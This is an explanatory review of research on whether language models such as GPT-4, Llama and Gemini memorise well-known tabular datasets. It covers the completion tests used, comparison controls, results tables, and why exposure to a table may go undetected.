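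Rows in which every value is −9 can also distort the feature completion test, because the missing value is easy to infer from the others. GPT-4 gave the right number of months since the oldest account opened for 14 of 250 FICO applicants (5.6%), so the −9 rows alone might account for its correct answers.

A table with few exact duplicates can still have this problem. Only 1.99% of the rows in Iris are duplicates, a smaller share than in FICO, but many others differ from another row by a tenth of a centimetre in one or two measurements. A model that writes typical measurements for the right species will sometimes match an actual row. Bordt and colleagues therefore warn that a model could complete some Iris rows by chance or by prediction.

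Sorting makes neighbouring rows alike, so whole rows become easier to predict, as well as first tokens. In a file of daily readings, the next date is certain and a slowly changing measurement may well repeat. Other values follow from the rest of the row, such as a total that the model can add up. The education number in Adult is another example, because its entropy is zero once the prompt has given the education in words. The binomial formula remains correct in all these cases, but the tester has to use a much higher q.

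Finally, the prompt contains the answer if one of the example rows is the row under test or a duplicate of it. An API model with web search could also fetch the file during the test, so testers should switch such tools off.

### Judging the results by hand

Because of these complications, Bordt and colleagues set no numerical threshold. They looked at the counts and the structure of each table, then marked each result as evidence of memorisation, no evidence, or ambiguous. The drawbacks are that another researcher can't repeat the judgement by following a rule, and that the people judging knew which tables were old and which were new.

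In practice they seem to have erred towards caution. They marked two of GPT-3.5's results as ambiguous: its first token result on Iris, which is 3.4 standard deviations above the baseline, and its completion of 18 of 250 Diabetes rows. A guesser with a 1% chance on each row would get 18 or more right less than once in a billion tries. According to the developers' own guidance for Tabmemcheck, even a few correct rows of this table are fairly strong evidence. A formal test would have turned some of the ambiguous results into positive ones without changing the clear ones, since most of the completion rates were either close to zero or very high. The lack of a rule matters more for later studies that copy the method and get intermediate results.

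### Comparing with data the model cannot have seen

A tester seldom knows q exactly, but can estimate it by running the same test on comparable data from after the model's training. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue that a claim of memorisation is valid only relative to such a comparison. Their most extreme example is a "parrot" prompt, which contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. They tested OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chat model whose training data are public, on the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. The model repeated 70.1% of the old openings and 70.6% of the new ones exactly. Without the new openings, a tester could have mistaken this copying for memorisation.

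The same thing can happen less obviously. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a sentence as memorised if a computer search can find a prompt shorter than the sentence that makes the model produce it. With a slightly relaxed version of this procedure, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous 17-token remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. That prompt contained several words of the remark.

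A tester who keeps rewording a prompt until the right row appears does something similar by hand, because each choice puts a little information about the answer into the prompt. Testers can prevent this by settling on the prompt before they look at any results. Bordt and colleagues used the same few templates for all their tables, so the objection does little to weaken their findings.

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal procedure, which they call a conformal test. The tester gives every passage a score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct continuation. The passages under test are the candidates, and N comparable passages that the model can't have seen serve as controls. For a candidate s, the tester computes

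p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

and claims memorisation only if p̂(s) is at most some level α chosen in advance. If the model has not seen s, and s is otherwise like the controls, then s is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 scores. The chance of a false claim is therefore at most α. With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, for example, a candidate has to score higher than the fifth-best control. Parrot prompts need no special rule here, because they raise the scores of the controls just as much.

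The comparison made a large difference for short completions. Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of the same model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and asked for the next 10. It got 7.54% exactly right, compared with 1.84% for passages from after the cutoff. When they asked for 50 tokens instead, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only new passage the model completed overlapped with its training data.

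They conclude that studies relying on short matches without controls risk overclaiming, and cite *Speak, Memory*, which tests models on missing names in novels, as an example. The feature completion test is its counterpart for tables and relies on even shorter matches, sometimes a single number. But length matters only because longer passages are usually harder to guess. A model may guess ten tokens of an encyclopaedia article because they finish a stock phrase, but it can almost never guess a six-digit survey weight, which takes up only a few tokens. The objection is therefore much weaker for random measurements, provided that the tester checks how often the most common value occurs. It still applies to columns like occupation, which a model can largely infer from education and income.

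Suitable controls for tables can be hard to find. Cooper and colleagues point out that Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story to compare with the old ones. Similarly, no one can add new flowers to the measurements Fisher published in 1936. For Adult, ACS Income is a fairly close match, though its columns and wording differ. Bordt and colleagues tested new tables and found almost no correct completions. This is reassuring, but five comparison tables can't support a strong statistical claim about whole tables, because the smallest possible value of p̂ with N = 5 is 1/6.

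Treating each row as a candidate gives many more controls. Another way to make controls is to change a few digits in every row, as Bordt and colleagues did for a different purpose. One could then test whether the model completes the altered file as often as the original. A model that never saw the table should do about equally well on both, as long as the changes preserve the patterns in the data. If an API returns no probabilities, the score could be the Levenshtein distance between the model's answer and the correct row, with smaller distances ranking higher.

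### Memorised, but out of reach

With access to a model's probabilities, researchers can find evidence of memorisation in text that the model would almost never write. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and to passages of a later novel by the same author. 50-token passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a probability above 10⁻²¹, but no such passage of the later novel did after the researchers removed quotations of older texts.

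If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of the book that a tester could extract drops from 68.5% to 12.3%. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a text "extractably memorized" only if its score beats the controls and a tester could obtain it within a realistic number of queries.

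Someone testing a model on a table through an API at temperature 0 makes one attempt per row, so a correct row easily meets the second condition. They still have to show that a model that had never seen the table would have failed.

### Completing text that was removed from training

A different objection is that models can complete text that was never in their training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They looked for 50-token passages whose second half a model could produce exactly when given the first half, and found about 152,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then removed every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40%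 of them.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* and got an even higher figure. They removed 1,000 memorised passages from the training data of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and the retrained model completed 74.4% of them.

Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for a random selection of the passages and found near-duplicates of every one, which the filter had missed because they were not identical. Bordt and Pawelczyk note that many of the passages in their experiment came from software licences and other boilerplate, which appears on the web in many slightly different versions. When Liu and colleagues also removed all text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a passage, the rate fell from 40% to about 1%. Many of the remaining passages were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting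 in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had produced a complex passage without similar text in its training data.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could produce such cases on purpose. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some experiments they replaced many of the tokens with random ones, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. After brief further training on the damaged copies, models could often write out the original. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, reproduced a text after training on copies that each had half their tokens randomised. Training on short overlapping pieces of a text worked much less well.

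Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training text is in effect part of the training data, so completing it does reflect memorisation. The disagreement is largely about what counts as being "in" the data. Their view is more useful to someone worried about contamination, because a model that learned the Diabetes rows from a file with different column names, or with 33.60 in place of 33.6, has still seen the answers.

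Neither of the explanations that Liu and colleagues found allows a model to recite random measurements it has never seen. A counting pattern can explain the passenger numbers in Titanic, but no pattern leads to a pedigree score of 0.627. Near-duplicates can explain that score only if they contain it. Consistent recall of such values therefore shows that they were in the training data in some form, though not necessarily as part of the tester's file. For instance, a model could have learned Adult's survey weights from the original census records without seeing the extract that machine-learning researchers use.

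## Which tables have language models been shown to reproduce?

The strongest evidence of memorised tables comes from two OpenAI models of 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could reproduce much of four small tables (Titanic, Iris, Wine and OpenML Diabetes), but only the opening rows of two large ones, Adult and California Housing. In tests, other models have mostly reproduced only a table's opening rows, with Iris as the main exception.

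### Small and large tables in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Bordt and colleagues ran most of their tests on model versions that OpenAI released in June 2023, but used versions from January 2024 for ICU and the two ACS tables. They repeated the memorisation tests with the January version of GPT-4 and got similar results.

Both models passed the header test on all six older tables and on none of the five comparison tables. The two tests that reach into the body of the file gave these counts:

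| Table | Rows completed, GPT-3.5 | Rows completed, GPT-4 | Missing values supplied, GPT-3.5 | Missing values supplied, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 238 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | Not run | Not run |
| Wine | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 77 of 178 | 131 of 178 |
| OpenML Diabetes | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 237 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
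| California Housing | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |
| FICO | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 |
| Spaceship Titanic | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 |
| ICU | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| ACS Income | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| ACS Travel | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The Titanic result is the hardest to explain without memorisation, because every row includes a name, a ticket number and a fare. Reproducing single Iris rows is weaker evidence, since many rows are nearly alike. But GPT-4 could also write out all 151 lines of the Iris file from the first couple of rows, which it could not have done by guessing. Bordt and colleagues say that GPT-4 can consistently generate all of Wine too, but this seems overstated, given that it completed only about half of the rows.

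GPT-4 supplied 243 of 250 missing pedigree scores in the Diabetes dataset, which suggests that it could reproduce roughly 94% to 99% of that column, but it completed fewer than a third of the rows. Row completion, unlike feature completion, requires the model to have memorised which patient comes next in the file, and this seems to have been the hard part. GPT-4 got the first token right for 95 rows and the whole row right for 79. If the first-token and row-completion tests used the same rows, it completed about five out of six of the rows it had started correctly.

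The same distinction explains most of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 supplied about as many Titanic names and Diabetes pedigree scores as GPT-4, but it completed far fewer rows of Diabetes, Iris and Wine. So on Diabetes, at least, it could supply individual values nearly as well but was worse at producing them in order.

GPT-4 could continue the Adult file from the top for many rows, including the survey weights, but it gave none of the 250 missing weights correctly when tested on random rows. Some of its wrong answers were real weights that belonged to other people. In a printed run of 25 rows, it answered 234721 and 209642 more than once each. These are the weights of the fourth and eighth people in the file, so when GPT-4 could not produce the correct weight, it apparently repeated one of the few it had memorised.

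The few correct answers on the comparison tables don't show recall. Repeated rows of missing-value codes probably explain the FICO results, and a model can sometimes guess an occupation from a person's education. The two correct names on Spaceship Titanic have no such obvious explanation, but 2 out of 250 is far fewer than the 236 on Titanic.

All four tables that the models could recite have fewer than 900 rows, while Adult and California Housing have more than 20,000. This doesn't establish that size explains the difference, because there are only six tables and none of intermediate size. Size also can't be the only factor, since GPT-4 completed 89% of its Titanic rows and 51% of its Wine rows, even though Titanic has five times as many rows.

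### Open models up to 405 billion parameters

Bordt and colleagues gave the header and row completion tests to five models released in 2024 whose weights anyone can download. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. They published verdicts for these models but not the counts.

| Model | Titanic | Adult | OpenML Diabetes | Wine | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Header unclear, rows no | Neither | Neither | Neither | Header unclear, rows yes |
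| Gemma 2 27B | Both | Header only | Header only | Header only | Both |
| Llama 3 70B | Header only | Header only | Header only | Header only | Both |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Header only | Header only | Header only | Neither | Both |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Header yes, rows unclear | Header only | Header only | Header only | Both |

In this table, no model passes row completion on Diabetes or Wine, although GPT-4 passed on both. Four of the five models could still continue the top of the Diabetes file. One would expect this pattern if the opening rows of a table appear on the web much more often than the rest.

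The smallest model, OLMo, did worst, which fits the general finding that larger models memorise more. Among the other four, size explains little of the difference. Gemma 2 passed the row completion test on Titanic, but the result for Llama 3.1, which is fifteen times as large, was ambiguous. Differences in training data may matter as much as the number of parameters.

None of the five models showed signs of having memorised FICO. On Spaceship Titanic, every result was negative except Llama 3.1 405B's header test, which was ambiguous. The table had been public for two years when Meta released that model, so it was no longer a safe comparison. Silvestri and colleagues later ran the same tests on six open models and got near-zero scores on Adult and Titanic.

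### A survey of fifteen models

Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025), in *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data*, covered far more models but used looser criteria. They tested fifteen models on nine tables: Adult, California Housing, Iris, Wine, Titanic, Bank Marketing, German Credit, Spaceship Titanic, and a table on thyroid cancer recurrence that appeared after all the models had been trained.

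They use "contamination" broadly, for any sign that a model knows a table or facts about it. Three of their nine tests concern such facts: the model lists the columns from the table's name, does so again with some of the columns given, or names the table from its columns. They class the other six as memorisation tests. In these, the model has to

- name the table from four of its rows,
- list the values that occur in a column,
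- list them again after seeing four example rows,
- fill in the last three cells of a row,
- write the fifth row of the file after seeing the first four, or
- fill in a single missing cell.

A program judges the answers. For tests that ask for names or categories, it looks up each expected word in an English dictionary. If any are not in the dictionary, the model's answer needs to contain only one of them to count as a hint of contamination. If all are ordinary English words, the answer must contain every one. The model passes the test if it meets this condition at least once. For tests that ask for parts of rows, every missing value must appear in the answer exactly. Limits on answer length, which range from 16 to 512 tokens, make accidental matches less likely.

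The dictionary rule makes the tests fast and repeatable, and Ronval and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to produce a non-English word by accident. But a model can learn such a word from somewhere other than the table. A model that had read only a description of Adult could pass by writing "fnlwgt". Spaceship Titanic and the original Titanic table both have a column called "PassengerId", so a model that knew only the original could pass on Spaceship Titanic.

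A model can also pass some of the memorisation tests easily without having memorised any rows. Each row appears in the default prompts as a sentence that includes the column names, so a model can recognise Iris from the words "sepal" and "petal" alone. The last three cells of an Adult row are weekly hours, country and income. In four of the file's first eight rows they are 40, United-States and <=50K, which a model could easily guess. Ronval and colleagues point out that a column with two possible values is easier to complete than one with sixteen.

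The table below shows a score between 0 and 1 that combines the results of the nine tests. It also shows accuracy on a membership test, in which the model has to say whether a row is original or has one value swapped in from another row, and on predicting each dataset's target column with no examples (zero-shot) or one example per class (one-shot).

| Model | Year | Parameters | Contamination score | Membership | Zero-shot | One-shot |
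|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 2023 | Not published | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Not published | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | Not published | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | Not published | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | Not published | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 8 billion | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
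| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 8 billion | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Gemma | 2024 | 7 billion | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Mistral | 2023 | 7 billion | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 9 billion | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Phi-3 | 2024 | 3.8 billion | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Phi-2 | 2023 | 2.7 billion | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
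| GPT-J | 2021 | 6 billion | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| T0 | 2021 | 11 billion | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Ronval and colleagues conclude that larger and more closed models are more likely to be contaminated. Their data can't separate the effect of size from that of being closed, because hardware limits restricted them to the smallest version of each open model. Age may also matter, since the two models from 2021 have the lowest scores even though one of them, T0, is the largest open model tested. The order of the top models means little, because the gap between Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4 is only two or three results out of 81 if each test on each table counts equally.

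On the membership test, random answers would score 0.5. The scores of 0.59 to 0.70 are too high to be luck over 900 rows, but a model could reach them without having seen the tables. A swapped value can make a row implausible, for example by pairing "Husband" with "Female", and a capable model would notice that even in an unfamiliar table. Scores far below 0.5, like Gemma's, come from answers other than yes or no. The same problem affects the prediction scores. Models with higher contamination scores tended to predict better, but T0, with almost no detected contamination, did slightly better than Gemini 1.0 without examples.

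The completion tests were the hardest for all the models, and Titanic was the only table on which the models often passed them. Ronval and colleagues suggest that its unique passenger numbers helped. That would make the result weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model can produce the next passenger number by counting. GPT-4 failed more completion tests than it did for Bordt and colleagues, even though both groups tested the January 2024 version. Ronval and colleagues attribute this partly to counting only exact matches, but Bordt and colleagues did the same. A more likely reason is that the newer tests often show the model randomly chosen rows instead of consecutive ones, so it can't use the file's order as a cue.

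For most model families, newer versions scored higher. The exceptions show how much a score depends on how a model responds. Gemini 1.5 often replied that it lacked the information to answer in cases where Gemini 1.0 had passed. Gemma 2 sometimes wrote program code instead of an answer. Changing the serialisation made little or no difference in the four models on which it was tried.

No model passed any of the knowledge tests on the thyroid table, and Ronval and colleagues take this as a sign that false positives are unlikely. The result is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a single table. They were more worried about false negatives, and say that the best check would be to train models with and without the tables, which they lacked the resources to do. Their study is good evidence that knowledge about well-known tables is widespread, but it adds little to the evidence that models can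 recite the rows.

### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers sometimes report memorisation on even weaker evidence. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), a paper on synthetic data, reports that GPT-4o memorised a heart disease table because it listed the column names correctly and wrote realistic rows in two Tabmemcheck tests. Realistic rows that don't match rows in the file are evidence of dataset knowledge, not memorisation.

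Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They removed every row of one class from the examples in the prompt and asked the model to classify those rows. A conventional classifier scores zero on this task because it can't predict a class it has never seen. Claude recovered almost all of the original labels for Iris and a breast cancer table, and most of them for Wine and a bank table.

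This shows that the model used information beyond the examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki call it direct evidence of memorisation, but the model needn't have recalled any rows. Someone who knows that the Iris dataset has three species but sees examples of only two can infer that flowers of a different size belong to the third.

Two papers from 2026 concern MovieLens-1M, a collection of files with film titles, users and ratings that researchers use to test recommendation systems. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* compares several ways of extracting the files from Llama models. Handwritten prompts worked only occasionally, while automatically optimised prompts recovered a moderate share of the film entries exactly. No method worked for the user and rating files. The paper attributes this difference to titles carrying meaning, whereas user numbers and ratings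 are mostly arbitrary figures. That may be part of the reason, but the pedigree scores in the Diabetes dataset show that a model can also memorise arbitrary figures.

*Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier work that found memorisation rates for MovieLens-1M of 80.76% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for Llama 3.1 405B. The gap is similar to the one between GPT-4 and the open models on Diabetes and Wine.

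Many evaluations do not test for verbatim reproduction. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) compares language models with conventional methods on 18 standard tables and treats it as almost certain that the tables were in the training data. To look for an effect of this exposure, it rates each table's fame from 1 to 5. It finds no significant link between fame and the models' performance, but describes the rating as a weak instrument.

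### Adult in late 2026

The most recent results on verbatim reproduction are for Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. *CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) presents a method for generating synthetic data that protects privacy, and uses Adult as a test table. To check whether the model had already memorised Adult, Nnona ran Tabmemcheck at temperature 0 with the model's reasoning switched off. The 304 queries cost 33 US cents in total.

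Given the column names and the first few characters of row 1, the model reproduced rows 2 to 25 exactly, including the survey weights. At random places in the file, it did no better than GPT-4 had. It completed 0 of 25 rows when given the ten preceding rows, and filled in 0 of 25 missing survey weights. It got 8 of 25 first tokens right, compared with 7 for always guessing the most common one.

Nnona also removed values from the categorical columns. The model gave the right education for all 25 people, but the prompt still contained the education number, which determines the answer. It gave the right occupation for 7 of the 25 (28%), while a conventional classifier trained on the other columns was right 39% of the time. The model was not clearly better than the classifier in any of these columns, so its correct answers are not evidence that it had memorised the rows.

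On Adult, little seems to have changed between the GPT-4 of 2023 and the Gemini of late 2026. Both could reproduce the top of the file but not the rest. The comparison is loose, because the models come from different companies and the newer test was ten times smaller. GPT-4's score of 0 out of 250 makes a success rate above about 1% unlikely, but with Gemini's 0 out of 25, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. The newer test also used a Flash model, so its result may not hold for Google's largest models.

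Gemini 3.6 Flash also reproduced the opening rows without being asked for them. In one of the controls for the synthetic data method, Nnona gave it a one-line description of the table, the column names and the two income labels, and asked for 25 realistic rows at a time. About 70% of the rows it returned were exact copies from the real file (208 to 211 in each set of 300, and 697 to 703 in each set of 1,000). The copies in a set of 300 came from 22 to 24 different rows, each repeated about nine times. Each set of 300 took twelve queries, so the model must have reproduced the top of the file in response to most of them.

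Almost all the copies came from the first 27 rows. The exceptions were row 99 and row 32,560, which is at the end of the 32,561-row training file. Software that displays a long table often prints the first and last few rows, so published notebooks could also explain why row 32,560 was copied.

GPT-3.5 had behaved quite differently when Bordt and colleagues had it generate California Housing rows, which they describe as new samples and not copies from the training data. The request may have made a difference, as well as the model and table, because asking for 25 lines of CSV under the original column names is close to asking for the start of the file. When Nnona instead gave Gemini 3.6 Flash approximate statistics from the table and exact counts to match, the output contained none of the file's first fifty rows.

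## Why can a model that saw a table fail to reproduce it?

Gemini 3.6 Flash recited the top of the Adult file but none of the rows that Nnona took from further down. The rest of the file may never have been in its training data, but there are other possible explanations. For a tester to see a row, the table must have been in the training data, the model must have stored the row, the prompt must retrieve it, and the service must return it. The tester usually can't tell which of these conditions failed, because the result is a wrong answer in each case.

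Bordt and colleagues describe the problem in the language of statistical tests. They call their tests highly significant, meaning that a model is very unlikely to pass without having memorised something. But they say that one can conclude little about the tests' power, which is the probability of detecting exposure when there was exposure. For a single row, the four links give

power = P(stored | in the data) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(returned | retrieved).

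If each of the three steps works 70% of the time, the test finds only about a third of the rows that were in the training data.

The tester wants to know whether the table was in the training data. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the tests on FICO, Bordt and colleagues suggested that the dataset's registration requirement might have kept it out. In a footnote, they add that the models may have seen the table without memorising it, or that the tests may not be powerful enough. The results alone don't show which explanation is correct.

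### How many copies it takes

The best evidence on storage comes from models whose training data researchers can search. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three such base models. Comma is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training, mostly on Danish. OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters and a training corpus of about 6 trillion tokens.

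The researchers drew 1,000 documents from each corpus and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. They sampled ten continuations per document at temperature 0.7 and checked whether the next 50 tokens were right. The table shows the share of correct continuations by how often the 100-token passage occurs in the corpus, with the number of documents in brackets.

| Model and corpus | 1 copy | 2 to 9 copies | 10 or more copies |
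|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, English | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100% (2) |
| OLMo 3, English | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

All of these documents were in the training data, so the figures measure the power of a completion test, which was between 1% and 2.2% over all documents. Treating each failure as a sign that the document was not in the data would have given the wrong answer for about 98% of the documents.

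Repetition matters, but no particular number of copies guarantees recall. OLMo 3 is more than four times as large as Comma, yet it did far worse on passages with ten or more copies. The group of 26 documents is small, and a few very common texts, such as software licences, may account for much of Comma's score. Comma's developers also trained it on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of about 464 billion, so it saw each document about four times on average. The number of copies in the corpus therefore generally understates how often the model saw a passage.

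The size of the training corpus probably matters too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted book passages, invented biographies and test questions in the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), so they could attribute differences in recall to the number of copies rather than the kind of text. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the texts less well than one trained on 100 billion. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models.

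Timing also mattered. When the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. Someone testing a commercial model doesn't know how many copies of a table were in the training data or when the model saw them.

*Hubble* reports that four copies of a Wikipedia passage in the training data measurably changed the probabilities that the 8-billion-parameter model assigned to the text. The model's written continuations showed a difference only from 16 copies, so a verbatim test would have missed the exposure at four.

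Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found a similar threshold with passages from old books. They trained models on 83 billion tokens and repeated some passages up to 128 times. After a 50-token prompt, no model could exactly reproduce the next 50 tokens of a passage that had occurred fewer than eight times. With eight copies, the largest model managed this for two passages. With 128 copies, it reproduced 8,000 tokens without a mistake for 248 of the 500 passages repeated that often. The smallest model's longest exact continuation at 128 copies was 7,000 tokens, for one passage.

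None of these experiments planted tables, so the thresholds are only a rough guide. A row of measurements should be harder to store than a sentence of the same length, because the model can't infer the digits from grammar or meaning. But a table row is often shorter than 50 tokens. The biographies in *Hubble* are the closest parallel, since each contains nine facts in a fixed pattern, including a random identifier. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised some kinds of facts, such as occupations, email addresses and identifiers, differently from others. A feature completion test of only one column could therefore miss a table whose other columns the model remembers.

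### Where in the file the row stands

Developers train a model on stretches of text of a fixed length, known as the context window. Xu and colleagues used windows of 8,192 tokens, and each of their book passages filled one exactly. Recall was best when the prompt began at the start of the window. If it began 64 or 128 tokens later, the models needed much longer prompts to recall much of the text, and they never did as well as they had from the start of the window. Increasing the model's size from 3 to 8 billion parameters did not help.

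If the effect carries over to tables, it puts the row completion test at a disadvantage compared with the header test. A row of Adult is roughly 50 tokens long, so a window of 8,192 tokens holds about 160 of the 32,561 training rows, and a randomly chosen row will rarely be near the start of a window.

The effect can't be absolute, though, because GPT-4 completed most Titanic rows from random places in the file. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect, because each book passage always occupied the same position in the window, whereas copies of a public table probably fall at many different positions. A model trained on such copies would probably rely less on the first few tokens.

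The study also found an exception to the usual advice to give the model a long prefix. When prompts started at the beginning of a passage, short ones worked best, especially in the smaller models. Longer prompts helped when they started later in the passage. So it still makes sense to show the model 15 rows in a row completion test, but a header test may work just as well with two rows as with eight.

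### One row written in three ways

A model may have memorised a row in one format and fail to reproduce it when the prompt uses another. Here is the second flower in the Iris file as it appears in the usual CSV, as a spreadsheet program might export it, and with the column names written out.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Usual CSV | `4.9,3.0,1.4,0.2,Iris-setosa` |
| Semicolons, shortened values | `4.9;3;1.4;0.2;setosa` |
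| Names and values | `sepal_length = 4.9, sepal_width = 3.0, petal_length = 1.4, petal_width = 0.2, species = Iris-setosa` |

All three forms describe the same flower, but they consist of different tokens. A model trained on many copies of the first form has learned that `4.9,3.0` tends to follow the line for the first flower. If the prompt shows that line with semicolons, the sequence may not have occurred in the training data. A capable model may still connect it to the comma-separated version, but it has to convert the row as well as recall it.

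Exact scoring adds a second difficulty. If the model recites the first form perfectly but the tester's file has the second, the answer counts as wrong because the two lines are 11 edits apart (four changed separators, two characters deleted from "3.0" and the five characters of "Iris-" deleted).

*Hubble* shows that testing a model in a different format from the one it was trained on can greatly affect the result. Wei and colleagues planted questions from WinoGrande, a test of choosing the right word for a gap in a sentence, in the training data. Some went in as complete sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When tested in the other format, the model did worse on the planted questions than on questions it had never seen. For questions planted as multiple choice, accuracy on gap-filling fell as the number of copies rose.

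These models were fairly small, and other results are more encouraging. GPT-4 supplied nearly all the missing pedigree scores in the Diabetes table from prompts that did not use the CSV format. *Hubble* also tested models trained on paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, and they could still supply personal details. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the larger model did better after many paraphrases than after many exact copies. So a table that circulates in several formats may be easier to retrieve than one that exists only as a single file.

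The amount of information in the prompt also matters. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the rest, but it did much worse if the prompt contained only the name. This favours the feature completion test, which gives the model everything in the row except one value.

Other differences between files affect some tests more than others:

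- If the rows are in a different order, every test except feature completion can fail, even for a model that has stored every row.
- If the columns are in a different order, the model has to rearrange the values as it writes them. This should matter less in feature completion, where each value has a label.
- If the file is another version of the table, with corrected values or differently coded categories, even perfect recall produces mismatches.

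The choice of file may have affected the near-zero scores that Silvestri and colleagues got on Titanic. They took the table from a copy that a user had uploaded to Kaggle, not from the original competition page. If that copy differs from the original in order or formatting, that alone would make the tests fail. The models may also have stored less of the table than GPT-4 had.

Their results on Iris also varied widely between models. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters completed 182 of 250 rows, while a Llama model with 8 billion completed 5. Silvestri and colleagues call the lack of detectable memorisation on Adult and Titanic unexpected for such common tables, and conclude that verbatim recall is an unreliable proxy for contamination. Their criticism is fair when a model fails the test, since it may still have seen the table, but it does not weaken the evidence from a pass.

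### Asking for the text and asking about it

Besides the openings of training documents, Barmina and colleagues used everyday sentences, sentences from new sources similar to the training data, a single common word, and no prompt. They searched the whole corpus for each answer. The table gives the share of answers that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

| Prompt | Comma, English | DFM Decoder, English | DFM Decoder, Danish | OLMo 3, English |
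|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| Sentence similar to the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| No prompt | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |

Prompts made of ordinary sentences rarely led the model to copy text, even when they were close in subject to the training data. This supports prompting the model with part of the actual file. The experiment did not include prompts that name a document without quoting it, so it doesn't show how well "Write out the first ten rows of Iris" would work.

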